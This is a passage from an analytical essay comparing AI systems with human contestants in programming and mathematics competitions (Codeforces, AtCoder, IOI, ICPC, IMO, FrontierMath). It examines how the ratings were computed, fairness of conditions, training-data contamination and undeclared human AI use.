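The other two Division 1-only contests gave similar results. A fast solver would need to be certain of solving problems rated about 1700 and have a 69–75% chance of solving those rated 2200–2400. From these contests, raoxj concluded that a system rated 2727 might reason about as well as a contestant rated about 2200–2300. raoxj then repeated the calculation assuming one wrong submission on every problem. The solver still had to reach the same problems, but needed a higher chance of solving them, between 79% and 93% in the three Division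 1 rounds.

The argument was reasonable given what OpenAI had published at the time, but it turned out not to explain o3's rating. A few weeks later, OpenAI's paper showed that o3 had received median human scores for the problems it solved, not full points for speed. OpenAI said the rating would have been even higher if it had used o3's real thinking time, with enough computers running in parallel.

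The per-problem results are even stronger evidence against raoxj's explanation. According to the rating formula, a contestant rated 2250 should solve one or two of the 18 problems rated 2500–2900, and one rated 2724 should solve about nine. o3 solved 13, so it was solving problems well beyond the level raoxj had in mind, regardless of the points it received for them.

Speed still affects other estimates. CodeElo, the 2025 benchmark whose rating equation many researchers use, treats an AI system as if it submitted its solutions in the first minute of the contest. raoxj's argument applies directly to ratings calculated this way, because a system can get the same rating as people who solve harder problems.

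Even OpenAI's method removes only part of the advantage, because using the median score corrects the points for the problems that o3 solved but does not put o3 under the same time pressure as people. People have two or three hours for the whole contest, so spending longer on one hard problem leaves less time for the others. o3 could work on all the problems at once and attempt each one a thousand times. A commenter on raoxj's post guessed that an average contestant at Master level could also perform at 2700 if given a week for a contest.

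Whether this is unfair depends on what the rating is for. If the aim is to find out which problems the system can solve, there is no reason to slow it down. But someone comparing its reasoning with a person's might prefer raoxj's proposal to give the system only a few minutes for a contest and then scale its submission times up to the normal contest length.

### The 2026 estimates

In *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (February 2026), Google announced a rating of 3455 for a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before it answers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the company used 222 problems from contests held between April and October 2025 and gave the system a single attempt at each. dhuamanilu (2026), a Codeforces user, pointed out that Google had labelled the result "No tools", so the system could not run its programs before submitting them.

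On these points, Google's test was stricter than OpenAI's test of o3, which allowed ten submissions and let the model run code. However, Deep Think can explore several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, so a single attempt uses more computation than one program from an ordinary model.

Google DeepMind gives no formula for turning the results into a rating. It used only problems that the website clist.by rates above 1500. This suggests that it estimated the rating from the difficulty of the problems Deep Think solved, because calculating a contest placing would also require scores for the easier problems. Leaving those out should make little difference to such an estimate if Deep Think solves nearly all of them.

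In the comparison table reproduced in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a rating of 2512, which is 943 points below Gemini 3 Deep Think. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a rating of 2352. Google tested the competing models itself and left out OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because of repeated connection failures.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a method closer to OpenAI's. DeepSeek took 14 Division 1 contests from May to November 2025, with 114 problems between them, and had the model write 32 programs for each problem. DeepSeek then repeatedly drew ten of the 32 at random, submitted them in random order, and assigned points by OpenAI's median-score rule. The final rating of 3206 is the average over all possible draws and all 14 contests.

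Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not rank the programs before submitting them. If only one of the 32 programs is correct, a random draw of ten includes it 31% of the time, whereas a good ranking might put it in the top ten every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro might therefore have scored higher under OpenAI's conditions. But its programs only had to pass tests written by DeepSeek's own experts, which may be less demanding than the official ones.

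*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reported the highest of these ratings, 3471, in September 2026. It also raised the ratings of two older models, V4 Pro from 3206 to 3348 and V4 Flash from 3052 to 3289. V4 Pro's score on MathArena Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 38% to 65% between the earlier paper and this one, so DeepSeek had probably updated the models themselves. Two ratings published under the same model name may therefore refer to different systems.

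The 16-point difference between 3471 and Gemini's 3455 means very little. Even if both systems had taken the same test, the formula would give the higher-rated one only a 52% chance of finishing ahead. The comparison with the best humans is also uncertain. The formula gives Benq, the highest-rated person in May 2026 at 3792, about an 86% chance of finishing ahead of a system rated 3471. Replaying old contests can't test that estimate, because the system's rating relies on the same formula.

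Other developers may have lost interest in Codeforces ratings, though the evidence for this is weak. The table in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has no Codeforces rating for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Moonshot's Kimi K3, although it lists many other scores for all three. Gaps in such tables often have mundane causes. For example, DeepSeek had earlier left out some results for two competitors because their services were too busy to respond.

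### The same model with different ratings

A rating applies to a whole system, which includes the model, its thinking time, its tools and the method for choosing its submissions. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated 2919 at the "high" reasoning setting and 3206 at the "max" setting, which allows much longer reasoning.

*Solvita* puts a model into a loop of four agents. The Planner restates the problem in mathematical terms and picks an approach, and the Solver writes and repairs the program. The Oracle builds tests, and the Hacker looks for inputs that break the program. Each agent also searches a store of experience from earlier problems for similar cases. In a test on 12 past Codeforces rounds, the loop raised the ratings of all three models from about 2700–2850 to 3000 or more.

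Most of the improvement seems to come from the four-agent loop, with a smaller share from the stored experience. On CodeContests, a separate set of programming problems, GPT-5.4 solved 40% in a single attempt, 68% with the four agents but no stored experience, and 82% with both.

AI companies have also published ratings for the three models that *Solvita* used:

| Model | Rating published by an AI company | Model alone in *Solvita* | With the agent loop |
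|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2352 (Google) | 2700–2850 | 3000 or more |
| GPT-5.4 | 3168 (DeepSeek) | 2700–2850 | 3000 or more |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206 (DeepSeek) | 2700–2850 | 3000 or more |

The companies' figures put Claude Opus 4.6 more than 800 points below the other two models, while *Solvita* puts all three within 140 points of each other. The tests used different problems, numbers of attempts and rating formulas, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the models themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to combine ratings from separate papers into one ranking.

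*Solvita*'s ratings also need some caution, because the models may have seen the contest problems and their solutions in training. The paper describes its contests, rounds 952 to 963, as later than the models' training data, but OpenAI's list of contests dates round 942 to April 2024 and round 969 to August 2024. *Solvita*'s rounds must fall between those dates, well before these 2026 models appeared. Seeing the problems in training would raise the ratings both with and without the loop, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than either rating. Even the difference could be too large if the agents' stored experience, which *Solvita* built partly from past Codeforces problems and their official solutions, included problems from the same rounds.

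Access to tools also affects ratings. Zheng and colleagues mention reports that o4-mini-high exceeded 2700 with a terminal and web search, but they estimated its rating at 2116 from single attempts without tools. The tools presumably explain part of the gap, but extra attempts and a different way of calculating the rating may also have contributed.

### When human contestants use AI

Every estimate from a replayed contest assumes that the human contestants' results and ratings are accurate. Codeforces has restricted the use of AI in its contests since September 2024, but people compete from home, where the site cannot see their other screens. Nobody knows how many break the rule. Forum users' estimates rest mostly on suspicious-looking code and sudden improvements, so they are closer to guesses than measurements.

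Undeclared AI use can make an AI system's estimated rating too low. In the earlier example of a contest with 1,000 humans rated 2000, a system in tenth place would get a rating of about 2817 by the method that uses Codeforces' expected rank. But nine newcomers, whom the site still treats as 1400-rated, might secretly use a strong AI system and finish ahead of the one being rated. The formula gives them almost no chance of doing so, because it uses their ratings and doesn't account for the help they had. The system being rated would drop to 19th place and its rating would fall to about 2695, even though it solved the same problems.

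The estimate can also be too high. People who keep using AI will rise to ratings they could not reach on their own. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 contestants hold ratings of 2600 that they earned with AI, but enter this contest without it and perform like everyone else. Tenth place now gives the system a rating of about 3052, because it gets credit for beating 100 contestants whose ratings overstate their ability.

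AI use also affects honest contestants, though more slowly. If 50 of the 1,000 use AI and take the first 50 places, an honest contestant in the middle of the other 950 finishes about 525th instead of 500th and loses about four rating points. The losses continue with each contest until the AI users' ratings have risen enough that the formula predicts their wins.

Problem ratings can shift as well. If people with low ratings use AI to solve a hard problem during the contest, Codeforces will rate the problem as easier than it is. An AI system that later solves it gets less credit.

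A claim such as DeepSeek's that V4 Pro ranks 23rd "among human candidates" is also uncertain because some people on the human list may have used AI systems to get their results. The very top of the list is probably more trustworthy than the levels just below it, since many leading contestants have also done well for years in supervised finals.

The o3 estimate is less exposed to this than the later ones. The 12 contests OpenAI used ended in August 2024, when widely available models were still weak at contest problems. GPT-4o's rating was 808, so copying its answers would not have helped anyone near the top of Division 1. Google and DeepSeek used contests from April 2025 or later, and o3 became available to paying ChatGPT users that April.

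## Live programming contests between AI systems and top humans

The finals of the major programming contests largely avoid the problem of secret AI use, so we can be fairly sure that the human results are the contestants' own work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) explains that contestants work under supervision and the rules bar outside help at the finals of the IOI and of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for teams of university students.

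A live contest also leaves fewer decisions to the people testing the AI system. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a small replay from November 2026 that shows why this matters. The testers took a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a Division 1 round five days earlier. That contestant, Kevin114514, finished it in the 110th minute of the two-hour contest, after about 39 minutes of work on it. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12½ minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15½.

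The problem was newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have seen it in training. But the testers picked it after seeing the human results, gave the models only that problem while the humans had seven, and checked the programs with their own tests instead of the official ones. In a live contest, the organisers choose the problems and the scoring before anyone knows how the system will do.

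The main weakness of a live contest is its small sample. A final has between one and twelve problems and takes place once. If an AI system were exactly as strong as each of 12 human finalists, it would still win one contest in 13, or about 8%. The margin of victory is therefore often more informative than the placing. A common time limit also doesn't make the contest equal, because a company can run hundreds of processors for the same five hours.

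### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

In AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, 12 human finalists and an OpenAI system had ten hours to work on a single optimisation problem. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won. He used to work for OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). OpenAI's system worked without human help and came second, after leading for much of the contest. A summary on SegmentFault gives Psyho about 1.81 trillion points and OpenAI 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. OpenAI's models were not good enough for the algorithmic division that year, according to Understanding AI.

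A year later OpenAI won both divisions. The 2026 heuristic final again had one problem, but lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants could resubmit as often as every five minutes, except overnight. Standings during the contest were provisional, and AtCoder decided the final standings by running each contestant's last program on new inputs. This made it harder to win by tuning a program to the inputs used during the contest.

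The organisers had chosen a problem they expected to suit humans, but OpenAI won easily. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is easier to interpret than a percentage margin, which depends on how many extra points a heuristic problem's scoring formula gives a better program.

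The algorithmic final took place the next day, with seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists their values. Total points decide the ranking, and time matters only for ties, with five minutes added for each incorrect attempt. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300 points. Only problems A and B plus one of the two 2,500-point problems add up to that total, and no human solved E, so tour1st must have solved D:

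| Problem | Points | tour1st | OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved | Solved quickly |
| B | 900 | Solved | Solved quickly |
| C | 1,500 | Not solved | Solved quickly |
| D | 2,500 | Solved | Solved after about three hours |
| E | 2,500 | Not solved | Solved last |
| Total | 8,300 | 4,300 | 8,300 |

After two hours, according to The Decoder, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, and no human had solved more than one problem. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the livestream that the two were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem within an hour.

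No human solved problem C, which the system finished quickly, but at least one human solved D, which took the system about three hours. Strategy may explain some of this, since a human with limited time might reasonably skip C to work on a problem worth 1,000 points more. But it also fits the earlier evidence from o3 that how hard humans find a problem is only a rough guide to how hard an AI system will find it.

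Psyho said AtCoder's algorithmic finals require a lot of thought but relatively little code. In the first half of 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that models did worst on problems that depend on an unexpected observation. Psyho probably meant something similar. If so, OpenAI's system won on the kind of problem where humans had recently had the largest advantage.

Minaiev said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it use more computation on each problem. The system had no internet access. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. By then, one of its systems had already achieved a perfect score at the ICPC finals, so the AtCoder problems were evidently much harder for AI systems than the ICPC ones.

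According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), maroonrk wrote all five problems, so they may reflect one setter's taste. But luck probably doesn't explain the result, because the system solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, and OpenAI had won a very different kind of contest the day before. The organisers had offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who beat the AI and came first, but they gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

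### The International Olympiad in Informatics

About half of IOI contestants win a medal. The top twelfth receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze. OpenAI's o1-ioi attempted the 2024 problems live and scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile, just short of bronze.

The limit of 50 submissions per problem greatly affected that score. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the system wrote thousands of candidate programs and chose 50 to submit. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The system had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but its selection method missed some of them. In a later replay, o3 scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit.

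In 2025 an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), ranking sixth against 330 human contestants, or about the 98th percentile. In August 2026, Nvidia ran its own system on the IOI problems during the contest in Tashkent, before they became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

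Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe how Nvidia's system used its 50 submissions for each problem. It first wrote 200 programs, grouped similar ones and submitted ten that differed from each other. The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the system used these scores and three of its earlier programs to write the next 200. After four such rounds, it wrote a final 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated and submitted the ten that seemed best. In total, it wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem.

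The live contest's time limit forced Nvidia to compress its model so that it would write faster, a trade-off that a replay might not have required. In tests on the 2025 problems, compression lowered the model's single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8% of the maximum but made it 3.7 times as fast. Nvidia judged that a larger number of slightly worse programs would earn more points in ten hours.

Nvidia also ran its standard method on the problems five times after the contest, without the larger final round. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest was about three points below Xu Qiwen's, so Nvidia's system would probably beat the top human on these problems most of the time. Xu Qiwen's score would presumably also vary between attempts, but repeating the contest wouldn't measure this variation fairly because a person would remember the problems.

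The live run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, so we rely on Nvidia's account that the run followed the contest's rules on time, internet access and submissions.

Two months later, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported a perfect 600 on the same problems. Its system runs a model through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying. Codeforces graded the programs on hidden tests. The score is higher than Nvidia's, but it comes from a replay of the contest, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would have done in Tashkent.

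A single olympiad has only six problems. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison, with 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads and an average of 60 official tests per problem. It compares the scores of 34 models on problems from 2023 to 2025 with those of the human contestants. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, at about the 82nd percentile, and the best freely downloadable model reached the 60th. According to the paper's summary, GPT-5 still fell short of the top medallists, and models had the most trouble with problems that required a clever new plan.

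GPT-5 fell behind the best systems long ago, so its percentile is a poor guide to AI in late 2026. But it is still useful to compare it with OpenAI's 98th percentile at the 2025 IOI. Both results are from that year, but OpenAI chose which system to enter in the IOI, while Zou and colleagues tested models that anyone could use. The contests and human competitors also differed, so we can't say how much of the gap was due to the system. Still, it would clearly have been a mistake to assume that GPT-5 would place in the top 2% at an average olympiad.

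### The ICPC World Finals

The 2025 ICPC World Finals, in Baku in September, had 139 university teams. Each team of three shared one computer and had five hours for 12 problems, with no partial credit. Teams were ranked by the number of problems they solved, then by total time, with 20 minutes added for each failed attempt at a problem they eventually solved.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) explains that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 minutes to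 a human team's time, but a team that solved 12 problems would still have finished ahead of one that solved 11.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, enough for second place. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it started ten minutes after the human teams and solved eight problems within 45 minutes. One of the ten was Problem C, which no human team solved.

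Problem C asks how to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a numerical priority. For any fixed set of priorities, it could find the best duct settings with dynamic programming, a standard technique that solves a problem by combining solutions to smaller subproblems. It then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to show that it only had to find the priorities that restricted the flow most. Those were easy to search for because the function is bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest.

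Human teams solved both problems that Gemini missed. Gemini was behind the best team overall but could still have helped that team reach a perfect score.

OpenAI and Google may not have competed under the same conditions. OpenAI said its system had the same problem files and five-hour limit as the students, and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions. But a commenter on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings quoted a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and thought Google's setup was much closer to the real contest. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI's system could have had the same problems and time limit as the students without their equipment restrictions. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

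There is no 2026 result yet. ICPC had scheduled the next finals in Dubai for 15–20 November 2026, but its website now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

### GrandCode and the strength of the field

In March 2026, a system called GrandCode finished first in three Codeforces rounds within nine days. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, call it the first AI system to consistently beat all human participants in live programming contests. They conclude that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers. The AtCoder finals later that year supported this conclusion for OpenAI's system, but the three Codeforces rounds are much weaker evidence for it:

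| Round | Date | Division | Time allowed | GrandCode finished all problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 21 March | 2 | 2 h | 51 min |
| 1088 | 28 March | 1 and 2 combined | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 41 min |
| 1089 | 29 March | 2 | 2 h 15 min | 57 min |

Two of the rounds were in Division 2, which is for lower-rated members. Stronger members can take part only unofficially, and the best have little reason to do so. "All human participants" in these rounds are therefore not representative of human programmers in general.

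Under the rating formula, a contestant's expected rank depends heavily on the field. A contestant rated 2900 has an expected rank of about 1.6 against 1,000 rivals rated 1600, and should often win. Against 12 rivals rated 3500, the same contestant has an expected rank of about 12.6 out of 13.

Li and colleagues write that GrandCode beat several legendary grandmasters. People at that level could have competed officially only in Round 1088, so that claim depends mainly on one contest. The result is still impressive, because GrandCode solved every problem in a round open to everyone with 49 minutes left.

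How GrandCode entered also raises doubts. It competed under three ordinary-looking usernames, averyjones1, yokeko and Vortex1, and Codeforces may remove accounts that it suspects of breaking its rule on AI use. For its official-looking placings, GrandCode held back solutions until the human contestants had nearly finished, so it earned fewer points for speed.

Li and colleagues therefore give two scores for each round. The lower one comes from a single account that submitted every solution. The higher one adds up the points each one earned when GrandCode submitted it separately, as soon as it was ready. In Round 1087, for example, the scores were 8,334 and 9,269. GrandCode was first by either measure.

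Submitting from separate accounts may also have given GrandCode an advantage, because it uses the judge's responses to improve its programs. If it learned from one account that a program was wrong, it could submit a corrected version from another without a penalty there. In a test on 50 Codeforces problems, 48 of its programs passed the official tests before it used this feedback, and all 50 passed afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out some penalties for repeated attempts, but they expect the effect to be small because no problem took more than four attempts and the penalties are low compared with the points for solving a problem early.

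Outsiders also cannot confirm that a secretly entered system worked alone. AtCoder, by contrast, announced OpenAI's participation in advance, and spectators could follow the system's attempts live.

The strength of the field matters for honest entries too. In May 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI placed 21st among 1,000 humans in a live AtCoder heuristic contest, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The agent later came first in another four-hour contest, ahead of 804 humans, with an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem setters had in mind. Sakana AI compares this win with OpenAI's second place at the 2025 World Tour Finals. But OpenAI's 12 opponents had all qualified for a world final, while the 804 had entered a regular contest. Judging which result was better would require knowing how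 many of the 804 were as strong as the finalists.

### How the conditions compare

The main contests differed in almost every condition that could affect the result:

| Contest and AI developer | Human field | Time | Submissions | Who ran the AI entry | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic 2026, OpenAI | World finalists | Two days | One every five minutes | OpenAI, in an official exhibition match | 1st |
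| AtCoder algorithm 2026, OpenAI | 12 world finalists | 7 h | Five-minute penalty if wrong | OpenAI, in an official exhibition match | 1st |
| IOI 2026, Nvidia | Nearly 400 school students | 10 h over two days | 50 per problem | Nvidia, unsupervised | Above the best human |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | 139 university teams | 5 h | 20-minute penalty if wrong | OpenAI, with an official judge | Above the best team |
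| ICPC 2025, Google | 139 university teams | 5 h | 20-minute penalty if wrong | Google, remotely, with guidance from the organisers | Equal to 2nd |
| Codeforces Round 1088, GrandCode | Anyone who entered | 2 h 30 min | Small points penalty if wrong | GrandCode's developers, secretly | 1st |

The AtCoder algorithm final is the best evidence that an AI system has overtaken the top human programmers at this kind of contest. It was an announced match against a very strong field, and the margin was large. The IOI and ICPC fields are also strong, but they exclude most of the world's best competitive programmers, who have finished school or university.

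Computing power is the condition we know least about. Nvidia is unusual in reporting that it used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once, which over ten hours would be at most 7,600 processor-hours. Ficek and colleagues therefore call the result a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

Extra processors help most when a system can try many ideas at once, and less when each step depends on the one before. This may be why OpenAI's system still needed about three hours for problem D. The time limit therefore constrained even a system with far more computing power than any human contestant.

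Nvidia tested a smaller model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, on a replay of the 2025 IOI. It averaged 468 points, above the gold threshold of 438.3, when it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 50. With a single program per problem, it averaged 291.

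## Mathematics tests that humans have also taken

A computer can mark a programming contest by running the entrants' programs, but the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest, requires written proofs that people have to read. An AI system's IMO score therefore depends partly on who marked it. Most mathematics tests written for AI avoid this problem by requiring only a final answer that a program can check. FrontierMath, one of the hardest of these tests, also has a human baseline.

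### How the olympiad works

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad. They must be under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two exams on successive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Markers called coordinators read the proofs and decide how many points to deduct for an error or a missing step.

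A correct answer without a proof earns little. On the last problem of the 2025 IMO, MathArena, which tests AI models on new contest problems, gave one point out of seven for a construction that reached the right answer. A single point can still decide a medal. In 2026, three members of the UK team scored 22 and received bronze, one point short of silver, according to British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

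### Gold-medal scores in 2025

Google DeepMind first reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, when two of its systems together scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in 2025 a version of Gemini Deep Think worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and finished within the students' time limit. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five.

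A score of 35 was the minimum for gold that year. According to IMO's *Results*, 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, five of them with full marks. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) counts 26 students above the two AI systems, which leaves 46 gold medallists with the same score as the AI systems.

So many people finished on 35 because the difficulty of the problems was unusually distributed. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates their difficulty on a scale where 50 means "brutal". He rated the five problems that the AI systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result therefore added little to what was already known.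 It points out that in May an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30, and that Google's 2024 entry had solved one rated 40. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new systems had passed either level.

The proofs support this reading. The hardest problem that the systems solved, number 3, can be solved by substituting prime numbers into the given condition and following the consequences. Problem 1, the easiest for people, gave the models more trouble. It concerns lines that cover a triangular array of points, and a person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, so removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence, while the AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra. Neither system found the right final answer to problem 6.

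Epoch AI was more impressed by the systems' reliability. Each had a single submission per problem, and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs. Publicly available models were much less reliable. *MathArena* (2025) found that the best of them outperformed the top 1% of human participants over its whole set of competitions, yet scored below 40% on the IMO proofs. That is less than 17 points, and a bronze medal required 19. The problems differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a model's results on answer-only contests can greatly overstate its ability to write a complete proof.

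### Who marked the proofs

IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI, which was not part of this arrangement, ran its model after the exam and recruited former IMO medallists to mark the proofs.

Even Google's claim to official status drew objections. *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of that year's olympiad, calls such claims misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few coordinators is different from having a submission graded through the olympiad's full process. It also calls for an arbiter outside the companies to set the conditions. The dispute matters less for the scores, because both companies published their proofs and any competent reader could check them. It matters more for the rest of the entries, because the IMO's review of Google's answers did not cover the system or how Google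 ran it. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

Unlike the students, a company can also withhold a bad result. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises this among several concerns about transparency, noting that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. The announced scores therefore show what the best systems could do, but not how AI entries did on average.

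### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants in Shanghai scored 42. So did at least six AI systems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), but the evidence for them varies:

| Year | AI system | Score | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators; the IMO's president confirmed the score |
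| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Announced by the company |
| 2026 | Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Private test by an investor, Deedy Das |

Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company called RedNote in English, has the strongest claim of the 2026 entrants. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to return their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said nobody helped the model during the test. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's entry was the smallest of three models in its family. Das's test is weaker evidence for any single system, but it would be surprising if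 all four of his results were badly wrong, given that two other developers had reached the same score.

These scores mean more than the 2025 golds because the exam had more hard problems. The gold threshold fell from 35 to 29. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* gives the median student's marks on the six problems as 7, 1, 0, 7, 2 and 0, so a perfect score required fully solving three problems on which the median student got at most one point. GLM 5.2, one of the weaker models in the same comparison, got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and zero on the other three. Those three were also the hardest for students, whereas o3's successes on Codeforces had matched how hard humans found the problems only loosely.

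Still, the seven students and the AI systems all scored 42, the maximum, so an AI system can now equal the top performers at the IMO but cannot beat them, however much it improves. The result also doesn't show whether a system barely solved the last problem or could have solved much harder ones. First place in a replayed contest has the same weakness, because no finite rating fits it.

### Students and mathematicians

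The people tied at the top were school students. For example, both perfect scorers on the US team were in high school, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). They were among the best in the world for their age at this contest, but the world's best mathematicians did not compete.

Professional mathematicians would not necessarily do better. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that many of them would need more than the allotted time to solve one of the problems. Olympiad problems reward speed and practice with a particular style of question, and a professor may have had neither for decades. A system that scores 42 would therefore probably beat most research mathematicians at the IMO as well.

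Contest ability carries over to research to some degree. Two of the four winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had won IMO gold as students, according to IMO's *News*. But they received the medal for research, which takes years and deals with problems whose answers aren't known in advance. Comparing AI systems with IMO contestants measures contest ability, and research ability only indirectly.

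### FrontierMath

FrontierMath was designed to test mathematics closer to research while keeping the marking automatic. Epoch AI asked expert mathematicians to write and vet original problems, so that models could not find the solutions online. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

Tier 1 problems are at roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 at graduate level and Tier 3 at research level. Tier 4 is a separate set of exceptionally difficult problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth. All but twelve are private.

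A model can reason at length and run Python code, but it must submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. A program compares that answer with the recorded one and gives one point or none. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model that guesses a pattern from small cases gets the same point as one that could prove it.

The method also depends on the recorded answers being right, and many problems had errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. An error in a problem or its answer can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so scores from before and after the correction are not quite comparable.

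When Epoch AI introduced the test in 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. The scores on Tier 4 have since risen very quickly:

| Model | Period | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Early 2026 | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% |

Epoch AI measured the June figures, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the tier as saturated. Two of the 43 problems are public, so 98% corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41.

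OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In 2025 it had 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. This access is a fair reason to be careful with OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain the general rise, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in Epoch AI's own test.

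### Forty people and 23 problems

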